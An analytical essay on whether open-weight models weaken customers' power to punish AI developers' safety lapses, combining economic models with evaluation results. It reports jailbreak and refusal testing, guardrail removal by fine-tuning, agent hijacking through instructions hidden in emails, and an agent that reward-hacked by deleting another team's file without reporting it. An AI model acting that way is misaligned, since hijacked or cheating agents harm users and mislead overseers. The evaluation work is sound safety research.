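# Open-weight models as a less safe alternative for customers who leave closed AI developers

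## What are open-weight models, and how can customers punish an AI developer by leaving?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to AI models and publish promises about keeping those models safe. Few laws enforce these promises, so some of the pressure to keep them has to come from elsewhere, possibly from paying customers, who can switch to another seller. Often, though, the cheapest alternative is an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, and its safeguards are generally weaker. A customer who leaves over a broken safety promise may therefore end up with a less safe product. If so, customers would have less power over AI developers than they seem to.

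### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a developer runs the network on very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in files. Anyone who has these files and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who does.

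The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Customers can use the model only through a service that the developer or its partners control, such as a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Some developers offer both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, sells access to closed models but also released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

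"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Many developers who call a model open withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but not rebuild it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Some developers also attach licences that forbid certain uses, though they have little means of enforcing them. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

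Customers have good reasons to want open weights even if no developer has broken a promise. A company can run the model without sending data to an outside firm, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or retire. Open-weight models are also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared costs for pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices for one kind of work, and the ratio could be quite different for drafting contracts or answering customers' questions, but gaps this large are enough to make an open-weight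 model the obvious alternative for a cost-conscious customer.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is a protection that the developer trains into the model itself. If someone asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour and the model declines, that refusal comes from its weights. A system-level safeguard sits around the model, and whoever runs the model has to add it. For example, an operator might close an account that produces scam emails by the hundred, or place a classifier (a smaller program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) between the user and the model.

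Neither kind of protection is dependable alone. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, so developers of closed models tend to layer several protections.

Publishing the weights affects the two kinds of safeguard differently. Model-level safeguards come with the files, but anyone who has the files can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers thousands of variants of advanced open-weight models whose guardrails have been deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. System-level safeguards apply only if the next operator installs them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but a user can leave it switched off. OpenAI called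 its gpt-oss documentation a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems, and it warned that businesses would in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own services.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model or publish a corrected one, but the copies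 already on other people's machines keep working.

### Three ways to use an open-weight model

How much protection a customer gives up by moving to an open-weight model depends on who runs it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the company that trains a model, the company that serves it, and the user are generally three different parties.

Some customers buy access to an open-weight model from its developer. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights and also sells access to its models through an API. On its own service, the developer can check who its customers are, monitor what they do, filter requests and close accounts, just as a closed developer can. But it may choose not to, and these measures are less effective than they would be with a closed model, because a user who loses an account can get the same model somewhere else.

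Others use a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models for customers as a paid service. Using one is much like using a closed model, with an account, a bill and an API. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 providers listed on the platform AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Speed, price and the limit on request length differed between providers of the same nominal model, and Li and colleagues also list "safety wrappers" (system-level safeguards) among the things that vary. Some customers go through a further intermediary. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes platforms such as OpenRouter, which put many services behind one interface and pass each request to one of several providers.

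A hosting provider can therefore enforce safeguards. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing models while they are in use and found that, for fifteen of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial operation. But a provider that competes on price, or would rather not know what its customers are doing, can leave the mechanisms off, and the model's developer has no practical way to make it turn them on.

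With self-hosting, the customer downloads the files and runs the model on its own or rented machines, and no outside party enforces any rules. The customer may install filters and keep logs, as banks and hospitals usually have reason to, but a customer with bad intentions will not. Self-hosting takes engineers and expensive chips, though it is no longer only for hobbyists. *Thomson* (2026), an account of one organisation's effort to build and run models under its own control, reports that the organisation's in-house system has served more than 40 million requests since April 2026. Running GLM-5.2 there cost 19.7% less than buying the same model from hosting providers.

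A customer who leaves a closed developer for a reputable host may therefore keep a good part of the system-level protection, while one who self-hosts has only the protections it builds itself. "Moving to an open-weight model" can mean either, and much of the later argument depends on which is more common.

### Why safety promises may depend on customers

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A few governments have begun to turn such practices into legal duties, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most AI risk management remains voluntary. A company that writes its own framework can usually rewrite it or quietly fail to follow it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models of the time without any public assessment against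 its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to disclosing one.

Customers might enforce an AI developer's safety promises when no regulator does. Suppose a developer promises to run certain tests before every release, but skips them to beat a rival to market, and customers find out. This is a lapse, meaning a broken safety promise that customers know about. Some customers then buy less or stop buying, and the lost revenue is the sanction. If the developer had expected to lose more than it gained by skipping the tests, it would have run them. So when the threat of leaving is fully effective, the developer keeps its promise and no customers leave.

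Any of these steps can fail. Developers have reasons to keep information about their testing private, so a lapse may never become public. Customers who do hear of one may not care, or may find switching too expensive. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists commercial constraints, along with reputational and legal ones, among the incentives for frontier companies to deploy their models safely. It is much harder to say how much the fear of losing customers contributes.

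The standard terms for how customers respond when a firm's product gets worse come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that they can leave and buy elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and press the management to do better, which he called voice. Economists had concentrated on exit and largely overlooked voice, although car buyers, for instance, could band together to demand safer vehicles. Exit can put strong pressure on a firm, but it doesn't explain why customers left. A developer whose sales drop in the month after a lapse cannot tell from the sales figures whether customers objected to the lapse, to the price or to a competitor's better model. A complaint can explain the problem, but it is easy to ignore if the customer clearly has nowhere else to go. Exit and voice therefore work best together, when a customer says what is wrong and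 could credibly leave.

That credibility depends on the customer's outside option, which is its best alternative if it leaves. This might be another closed developer, an open-weight model by any of the three routes, or doing the work without AI. A company that already runs its own models, like the one in *Thomson*, can shift work away from a closed developer quickly, but a company that has built everything around one supplier's tools may have no tolerable alternative for a year or more.

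### The claim that leaving is self-defeating

The strongest version of the claim begins with a developer of closed models breaking a safety promise. Its models are still safer than the open-weight models that are the best alternative for many of its customers. The customers most inclined to punish the developer are those who care most about safety, so they also have the most to dislike about the alternative. The developer knows this and gives little weight to their threats to leave. If some of them leave anyway, the more careful company loses revenue, and their work moves from a service where somebody can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw a faulty model to a setting where perhaps nobody can. On this view, customers can either make an empty threat or carry out a harmful one, and the developer can break its promises with little consequence.

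The claim doesn't apply to customers who can move to another closed developer with equally good safeguards. For everyone else, it combines two assertions that need separate answers. The first is that customers with a poor alternative are less likely to follow through on a threat to leave, so the developer has less to fear from it. The second is that when customers do leave, the world becomes less safe.

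Either can be true without the other. A developer whose customers care mainly about price and would leave over any embarrassment has good reason to fear losing them, even if their departure would spread much AI use across machines that nobody monitors. Conversely, a few small firms might move some routine translation work to their own servers, endangering no one and barely affecting the developer. Customers may also have reason to threaten a harmful departure, because they won't have to leave if the threat works. The next section examines these incentives using a formal model of the decision to leave.

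Some kinds of safety protect the customer, and others protect everyone else. Customers suffer directly when a model invents facts or writes faulty code. They also suffer from agent hijacking, an attack in which text read by an AI agent (a model that acts by itself, for example by handling email) makes it carry out an attacker's task. If a company's agent opens a message with hidden instructions and forwards confidential invoices to a stranger, the company bears most of the damage. But when a criminal misuses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the victims are people who never bought anything from the developer. Such people would also be harmed by loss of control, the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that current systems lacked the capabilities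 for this but were improving in relevant areas.

An accountancy firm with no interest in computer crime loses nothing it values by switching to a model without misuse monitoring. The lack of monitoring therefore does not weaken the firm's threat to leave, although it could matter a great deal to other people if less honest customers also switched. A model that attackers can easily hijack would put the firm itself at risk, and a developer that knows this can expect the firm to be more reluctant to leave. Customers who care about strangers' safety as well as their own will consider both risks, so leaving is hardest for the most conscientious customers.

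## How does a less safe alternative change the force of a threat to leave?

A developer deciding whether to skip a promised safety test has to weigh what it would gain against what it could lose if customers found out. Economists studied this tradeoff long before AI, mainly for goods whose quality buyers discover only after paying, such as restaurant meals and car repairs. Their models show how, and how much, a poor alternative for customers affects the developer's calculation.

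### When keeping a promise pays

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court or regulator could enforce them. In their model, a firm can secretly deliver the minimum quality at the high-quality price and keep the extra profit for one period. Every customer then finds out and permanently stops buying from the firm. The firm stays honest only if the profits it would lose on future sales are worth more than the one-time gain.

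With AI, customers may never hear about a lapse, and some of those who do will stay. Allowing for both possibilities gives this condition for keeping a promise:

g ≤ q × f × N × m × δ/(1 − δ)

On the left, g is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, such as the revenue from releasing a model two months early. The right side is the expected loss. The chance that customers find out is q, the share of customers who then leave is f, and the number of customers is N. The margin on each customer per period is m, meaning the price minus the costs the developer would save by not serving that customer. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. Losing a dollar in every future period therefore costs δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ).

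Suppose a developer has 100 business customers and earns a margin of $1 million a year on each. If δ is 0.9, the last factor is 9. If the chance of detection is 50% and a tenth of customers would then leave, the expected loss is $45 million. The developer would keep a promise if breaking it would gain $40 million, but not if the gain were $60 million. If a fifth of customers would leave, the expected loss is $90 million and the developer would keep the promise in both cases. This assumes that customers who leave never return. If they returned after two years, the factor would fall from 9 to 1.71, and the expected loss from $45 million to about $8.6 million.

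Klein and Leffler also found that a firm's honesty depends heavily on the sales it expects in the future. A firm with growing sales has more to lose, so it will stay honest on a thinner margin. A firm with a known closing date will cheat in its last period, and customers who foresee this won't trust it in earlier periods either. AI developers have been growing quickly, which should make them careful. But a developer may put little value on sales it could lose later if it expects whichever company reaches some milestone first to win the whole market.

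The outside option affects the force of the threat mainly through f. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers who leave a dishonest firm buy from other firms that offer the same quality at the same price. They lose nothing by leaving, so they all leave. If the best alternative is worse than the original product was, some customers will stay even though they know about the lapse and resent it.

### An alternative matters only if customers would take it

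Bargaining theory suggests that a customer's alternative affects the deal only if the customer would really take it. This prediction comes from analysing the best strategy for each side. The conventional method instead treats the alternative as a starting point and splits whatever remains. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested both methods on how people divide a sum of money when one of them could go elsewhere, and the strategic prediction performed well against the conventional one.

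Suppose two equally strong bargainers are dividing $100, and one of them could walk away with $30. Under the conventional method, that person gets the $30 plus half of the remaining $70, or $65. On the strategic account, the other side can ignore the $30, because nobody would give up $50 from an even split to take it. If the outside option were $60, the other side would have to offer $60, but no more.

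A developer has no reason to fear an open-weight model that its customers would reject even after a lapse, so a company that mentions such a model in contract talks has no more leverage than one with no alternative. The credibility of the threat also depends partly on preparation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, argues that a company can credibly leave only if it knows how long the move would take, how much performance it would lose and which parts of its system it would have to rebuild. Ramakrishnan would measure this in weeks of engineers' time. Changing the model's address in the software may take minutes, but moving an application built around one model's behavior can take far longer.

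The force of the threat also depends on how the alternative compares with the firm, not on how good it is in absolute terms. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, considers a firm whose customers see only whether each purchase turned out well, which depends partly on luck. If a monopolist always works hard, its customers eventually become so sure of it that they blame any failure on bad luck, and then it has little reason to keep working hard. When there are competitors, customers can leave after one disappointment, so the firm still has a reason to work hard. Customers choose by comparing the firm with its rivals, and the worst punishment they can impose is to take their best alternative. In the equilibrium Hörner studies, though, that alternative is another firm with an unbroken record of success. An open-weight model with weak safeguards is much less attractive, and its effect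 depends on how customers trade off safety against everything else.

### An illustration of who leaves

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Each customer compares a closed model with one open-weight alternative. Let B be the closed model's advantage in everything except safety, after allowing for its higher price and the cost of switching away from it. If B is negative, the open-weight model is better value for that customer, apart from safety. Let a be the weight the customer puts on safety. The closed developer's safety is s before the lapse and s′ after it, and the alternative's safety is o.

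A customer stays as long as the closed model is better overall. Before the lapse, this means that B + a(s − o) is at least zero. After the lapse, s′ replaces s. So the lapse drives away the customers for whom

−a(s − o) ≤ B < −a(s′ − o)

Customers below this band had already left, and customers above it stay despite the lapse. The band's width, a(s − s′), depends on how bad the lapse is and how much customers care about safety, but not on the alternative. Making the alternative less safe only moves the band down towards customers who like the closed model less. The sanction shrinks if the developer has few such customers.

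In this example, a = 1, s = 10 and s′ = 6, and 100 potential customers are spread evenly over values of B from −4 to 16, or five per unit of B.

| Alternative | Left before the lapse | Leave because of the lapse | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Safety 4 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Safety 8 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Safety 4, and 4 units cheaper | 10 | 20 | 70 |

With an alternative of safety 4, the band runs from −6 to −2, but there are no customers below −4, so ten leave. With an alternative of safety 8, the band runs from −2 to 2, and the twenty customers in it leave. The claim that a poor alternative protects the developer holds for these two cases, because half as many customers leave when the alternative is less safe. An alternative of safety 2 removes the threat.

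In the last row, the alternative again has safety 4 but costs 4 units less. This lowers every customer's B by 4, so the range is now −8 to 12. The band from −6 to −2 lies entirely within that range, and twenty customers leave, as many as with the much safer alternative. A fall of 4 units in switching costs would have the same effect. A less safe alternative therefore need not weaken the sanction if it is cheap enough or easy enough to adopt. Open-weight models are often far cheaper than closed ones, so this case may be common.

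The model also explains why customers who care about safety would respond to a lapse by switching to something even less safe. When o is below s′, the upper end of the band is negative, so everyone who leaves already considered the alternative better value apart from safety, for which they had been paying extra. After the lapse, the closed model is only 2 units safer instead of 6, which no longer justifies the price for these customers.

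Caring more about safety can weaken a customer's threat to leave. If a is 2, the band for an alternative of safety 4 runs from −12 to −4, and nobody leaves. If the alternative has safety 8, the band runs from −4 to 4, and forty customers leave. A lapsed developer therefore has most reason to fear losing its most conscientious customers when a safer rival exists, but can most easily take them for granted when the only alternative is less safe than itself.

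These results depend on the even spread of customers. If a rival closed developer sells a nearly identical product, many customers will be close to indifferent between the two. If the rival has safety 10 and the 100 customers have values of B between 0 and 5, the same lapse would drive away eighty of them. A developer could lose far more customers to one similar competitor with a clean record than to any number of open-weight models that most of its customers don't want. How customers have actually moved after past lapses is a separate empirical question.

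Selective discounts could also weaken the sanction. In the case where ten customers leave, each would stay for a price cut of 2 units or less, averaging 1. A developer that negotiates each contract separately could therefore keep all ten for 10 units per period. If it earns 10 units on each customer, losing them would cost 100. If the alternative had safety 8, the developer would have to pay 40 units to keep the twenty customers who would otherwise leave. Under the outside-option principle, the developer needs to match only the offers that customers would otherwise accept, and it can do so with money instead of better safety. A customer who wants the tests restored has to ask for that specifically and refuse the discount.

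Customers may also want to threaten a departure that they would regret. Take a customer with B = 0 whose alternative has safety 4. After the lapse, staying is still 2 units better than leaving, so the developer can dismiss the threat. The customer could make the threat more credible by signing a contract that ends automatically if the developer skips its promised tests. If the developer believes that the customer won't sign again, it may keep its promise, in which case the customer never has to leave. If the developer breaks the promise anyway, the customer either backs down or leaves and loses 2 units per period, and leaving may also harm other people. Because the developer cannot observe any customer's B or a directly, it may also have to take seriously some threats that customers wouldn't carry out.

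### Do open weights put pressure on safety or only on price?

Some writers think even mediocre open-weight models restrain closed developers, and that most of this effect occurs without any customers leaving. The essay *Open weights are quietly closing up* notes that hosting providers generally charge less than a tenth of what leading closed developers charge for the same amount of text. If the closed developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, it argues, a huge number of customers would switch, and this possibility keeps prices down. It compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which push drug companies to cut the prices of old treatments and compete by developing new ones.

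This argument borrows from the theory of contestable markets. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines a perfectly contestable market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without loss. A newcomer can copy an established firm, charge slightly less, and leave with the profit before prices adjust. The established firm therefore can't earn more than a normal profit, even if it currently has no competitors. The essay acknowledges that the market for leading AI models fits this description poorly, because a developer can't recover the cost of training a model if it leaves. Hosting fits better, because providers can rent machines, download weights that someone else paid to produce, and stop when the business is no longer profitable.

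Baumol also requires that customers see the newcomer's product as equal in quality. A hosted open-weight model may meet this requirement for customers who don't care about safeguards, but it doesn't for those who do, so the market for their business is much less contestable. The comparison with generic medicines hides this difference, because drug regulators require a generic to match the original closely, while nobody requires an open-weight model to match a closed model's safeguards. The customers who put the most competitive pressure on a closed developer are therefore likely to be those who care least about safety.

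That pressure could even work against safety. Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business and has disclosed that it benefits from wider AI deployment, argues that open weights give buyers "a credible right to exit", and that one advantage of this is to limit developers' power to decide which uses are acceptable. This helps a company whose legitimate medical questions a closed model keeps refusing. But it also makes it harder for developers to enforce sensible restrictions, since customers can leave over a rule as easily as over a broken promise.

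Low prices also make the promise-keeping condition harder to meet, because a developer that earns nothing on its customers loses nothing when they leave. Klein and Leffler showed that if competition pushes the price down to the cost of producing high quality, the firm will always cheat. They described what customers pay above this cost as a kind of "protection money". In a perfectly contestable market, m would be zero and threats to leave would have no force. AI developers are some way from this, because they have to charge more than their running costs to pay for training. Klein and Leffler treat such unrecoverable investments as collateral, since a firm that loses its customers also loses the return on those investments.

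Price competition can reverse the earlier result in the illustration. With a margin of 10 units per customer, losing ten customers costs the developer 100 units per period. If the alternative becomes 4 units cheaper and the developer keeps its price, the lapse drives away twenty customers and costs 200. If the developer matches the price cut, its margin falls to 6, ten customers leave, and the lapse costs 60. Before any lapse, the developer in this example would earn more by keeping its price (900 units against 600), but competition from other closed developers might force it to match the cut.

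In Kranton (2003), *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, the lowest price at which firms with steady market shares stay honest is the cost of high quality plus (1 − δ)/δ times the saving from low quality, where δ is the discount factor. Suppose a careful service costs $10 per customer, a careless one costs $6, and δ is 0.9. If every customer would detect carelessness and leave, a margin of 44 cents is enough to keep firms honest. If the chance of detection is one half and only a tenth of customers would then leave, the promise-keeping condition requires a margin of $8.89. Honesty is therefore harder to sustain when customers have a weak outside option and price competition is fierce, because the weak option raises the margin needed while competition lowers the margin available.

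Kranton also argues that firms may be unable to maintain the necessary margin. A firm can cut its price for one period and still be trustworthy, because its reason to be honest is the profit it expects from later sales. The cut is profitable if it wins customers who stay, so every firm has an incentive to make one. Kranton concludes that customers' ability to leave may not be enough to sustain quality, and that industry associations that can set standards and restrict entry may also be needed.

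However, more competition can sometimes make a firm more likely to keep its promises. *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) points out that competition reduces the profits of a firm with a good reputation but can reduce those of a firm with a bad reputation even more. The incentive to keep a promise depends on the difference between the two. To illustrate this with Bar-Isaac's formulas, suppose high and low quality are 1 and 0.8, high quality costs 0.1 per unit and low quality costs nothing, the firms' products are perfect substitutes apart from quality, and δ is 0.5. The firm then breaks its promise if it has no rivals, keeps it with one to four rivals, and breaks it again with five or more. But the rivals in this version of the model always produce high quality, so the result supports having a few reliable closed competitors more than having many cheap and unsafe ones.

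The strongest argument that competition improves quality comes from markets where price is fixed. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models buyers who see only a rough indication of each seller's quality and choose the seller that looks best, if it looks good enough. A seller that lowers its quality is less likely to be chosen when there are more sellers, so adding sellers either raises quality or makes buyers more willing to trust them. A hospital with a fixed budget might create this kind of pressure when choosing among AI suppliers. But if the indications of quality are too noisy, no trade takes place in the model, however many sellers there are. AI customers can test how well a model writes code far more easily than they can check whether its developer ran a promised safety test, so competition on quality may mostly improve coding ability.

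*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two AI developers that can each release a system now or test it for another period. Releasing first brings a larger market share, partly because customers find it costly to switch later, and a developer pays for only part of the damage if its system turns out to be unsafe. Even when testing would reveal every danger and both would earn more by waiting, each may release early for fear of losing the lead. In this case, competition increases g, the gain from breaking a promise to test. In other cases, developers wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

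*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to companies such as travel agencies, which bear the cost if a chatbot gives customers bad advice. The companies will pay more for a safer model, so the developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it bears none of the accident costs. But it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. The developer and each company bargain over the access fee, and the company compares the deal with the profit it could make without the developer's model. A usable open-weight model would raise that fallback profit, so it should lower the fee. Its effect on safety investment is harder to predict because the fallback profit also depends on how safe the developer's model is for competitors that still use it. Tsoy's analysis covers open investment decisions, but not secret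 lapses or catastrophic risks.

On balance, the contestable-markets argument is convincing for price. It applies to safety only where customers can see a safety failure and are harmed by it, and where developers still earn enough from each customer to mind losing them.

### Risks that fall on everyone

Every version of the model above assumes that customers put some weight on the kind of safety at stake. If that weight, a, is zero, both ends of the band are zero and no customers leave because of a lapse, however good the alternative is. For the most serious risks, a could be very close to zero even among customers who are well informed and worried.

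Suppose buying from a careless developer instead of a careful one raises the chance of a worldwide disaster by one in a billion, and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm from this purchase is $10,000. If that harm is divided equally among eight billion people, the buyer's share is about a ten-thousandth of a cent, which almost any difference in price or convenience outweighs. The buyer also still faces the risk from everyone else's purchases, whichever developer it chooses. A company that switches to a safer developer therefore bears all the expense and inconvenience of switching but receives almost none of the benefit.

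An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that create non-consensual intimate imagery, where the price of the product does not reflect the harm to victims. It says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. For risks of this kind, customers' threat to leave was already weak, so having only a less safe alternative weakens it little.

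One exception is when the same fault threatens both the customer and the public. If an AI agent secretly uses a company's computers for tasks that nobody authorised, the company pays for the computing time, and this may also be an early sign of a system that people would struggle to control. A company that leaves over its computing bill also puts pressure on the developer to fix the more serious problem, provided that the developer fixes the cause rather than just hiding the symptom. Some customers also refuse to deal with a careless supplier on principle, without calculating what difference their own purchase makes. A government buys on behalf of many of the people a disaster would harm, so it has more reason than a private company to consider that harm when choosing a supplier.

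## How much less safe are open-weight models than closed ones?

Evaluators test separately whether a model will help criminals, whether attackers can turn it against its own user, and whether it does its work honestly. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so no single score measures how safe it is. The results also depend on who runs the model. In several of the main comparisons, the closed model has all of its developer's safeguards, while the testers downloaded the open-weight model and ran it without adding any. That is a fair comparison for a customer who plans to self-host without safeguards, but it may exaggerate the loss of safety for one who moves to a careful hosting provider.

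### Refusing to help with misuse

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that was probably the most capable open-weight one available when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on the two kinds of cyber test that CAISI ran.

In one test, CAISI made 30 written requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or getting past a victim's defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

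In the other test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and told it to build working exploits, without stating any criminal purpose. The model worked as an agent for up to 300 messages on each of ten tasks and never refused. Criminals don't have to state their motives, so a model that refuses only openly malicious requests gives the public little protection. But security engineers also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused all such work would not help them much.

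GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear how useful the help would have been.

The nonprofit SaferAI found an even sharper contrast, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses). Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. An honest security firm would presumably have met many of the same refusals.

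Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The assessment doesn't show how much more often a closed model would have refused, because the two institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' maximum capabilities. In separate tests, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a finished program functions, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

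These results are much better than those for the Chinese models of a year earlier. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The evaluation compared countries as much as open and closed models, since its four US models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The US commerce secretary said in an accompanying statement that "American AI dominates", so confirmation from outside the US government is valuable. AISI's experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro supports the general finding for cyber tasks. However, GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks suggests that open-weight developers can train much firmer refusals than DeepSeek did.

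More recent tests still show a wide gap between the least and most secure models. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In a November 2026 contest with 24 models, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%.

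Closed models are safer partly because of the safeguards around them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested an OpenAI model before its launch in November 2026. SecureBio asked several configurations of the model for help with evading screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused, but an early version with the system-level classifiers switched off rarely did, which means that the classifiers had masked a weakness in the model's own training. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If OpenAI had released the early version's weights, customers who hosted the model themselves would have received no protection beyond its own rare refusals.

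A hosting provider may also add filters that make an open-weight model look safer than its weights are. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It warns that tests run through Z.ai's service or a hosting provider could give different results.

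### Resisting agent hijacking

Agent hijacking mainly harms the customer, so even a purely self-interested customer has reason to compare models on it before leaving a closed developer.

NIST reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details.

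GLM-5.2 did far better in July 2026, when none of the attacks in a CAISI test hijacked it. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and type of document, the testers first found the most effective of 31 public attacks, then used it in the actual test.

Developers can train a model against well-known attacks, though, so this test is the easier one to pass. In earlier work, CAISI concluded that evaluations need to adapt, because a system that withstands known attacks may have undiscovered weaknesses. CAISI therefore also used an automated system to keep searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. The evidence from this harder test is thin, since the test covered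 only one attack goal and one type of document, with five runs.

Newer open-weight models have not all matched GLM-5.2's performance on public attacks. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on Gray Swan's December results, gives hijacking rates under 15 attacks. The rate was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later version of Kimi K3. Two of Google's closed models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude models. Gray Swan's attacks and scoring differ from CAISI's, so the percentages cannot show whether GLM-5.2 would beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same test.

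How much this matters depends on what the customer does with the model. A travel agency is badly exposed to attack if its AI agent reads messages from the public and can issue refunds. If the agency uses a model only to translate its own brochures, an attacker has almost no way in, and the agency could switch to a weakly defended model without much risk to itself.

### Differences among closed models

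Switching from one closed developer to another can also greatly reduce safety, as Gray Swan's cheating tests show most clearly. An AI agent cheats, or "hacks" its reward, when it gets credit for a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

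Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and ran each variant five times. The following rates are the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Weights | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
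| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
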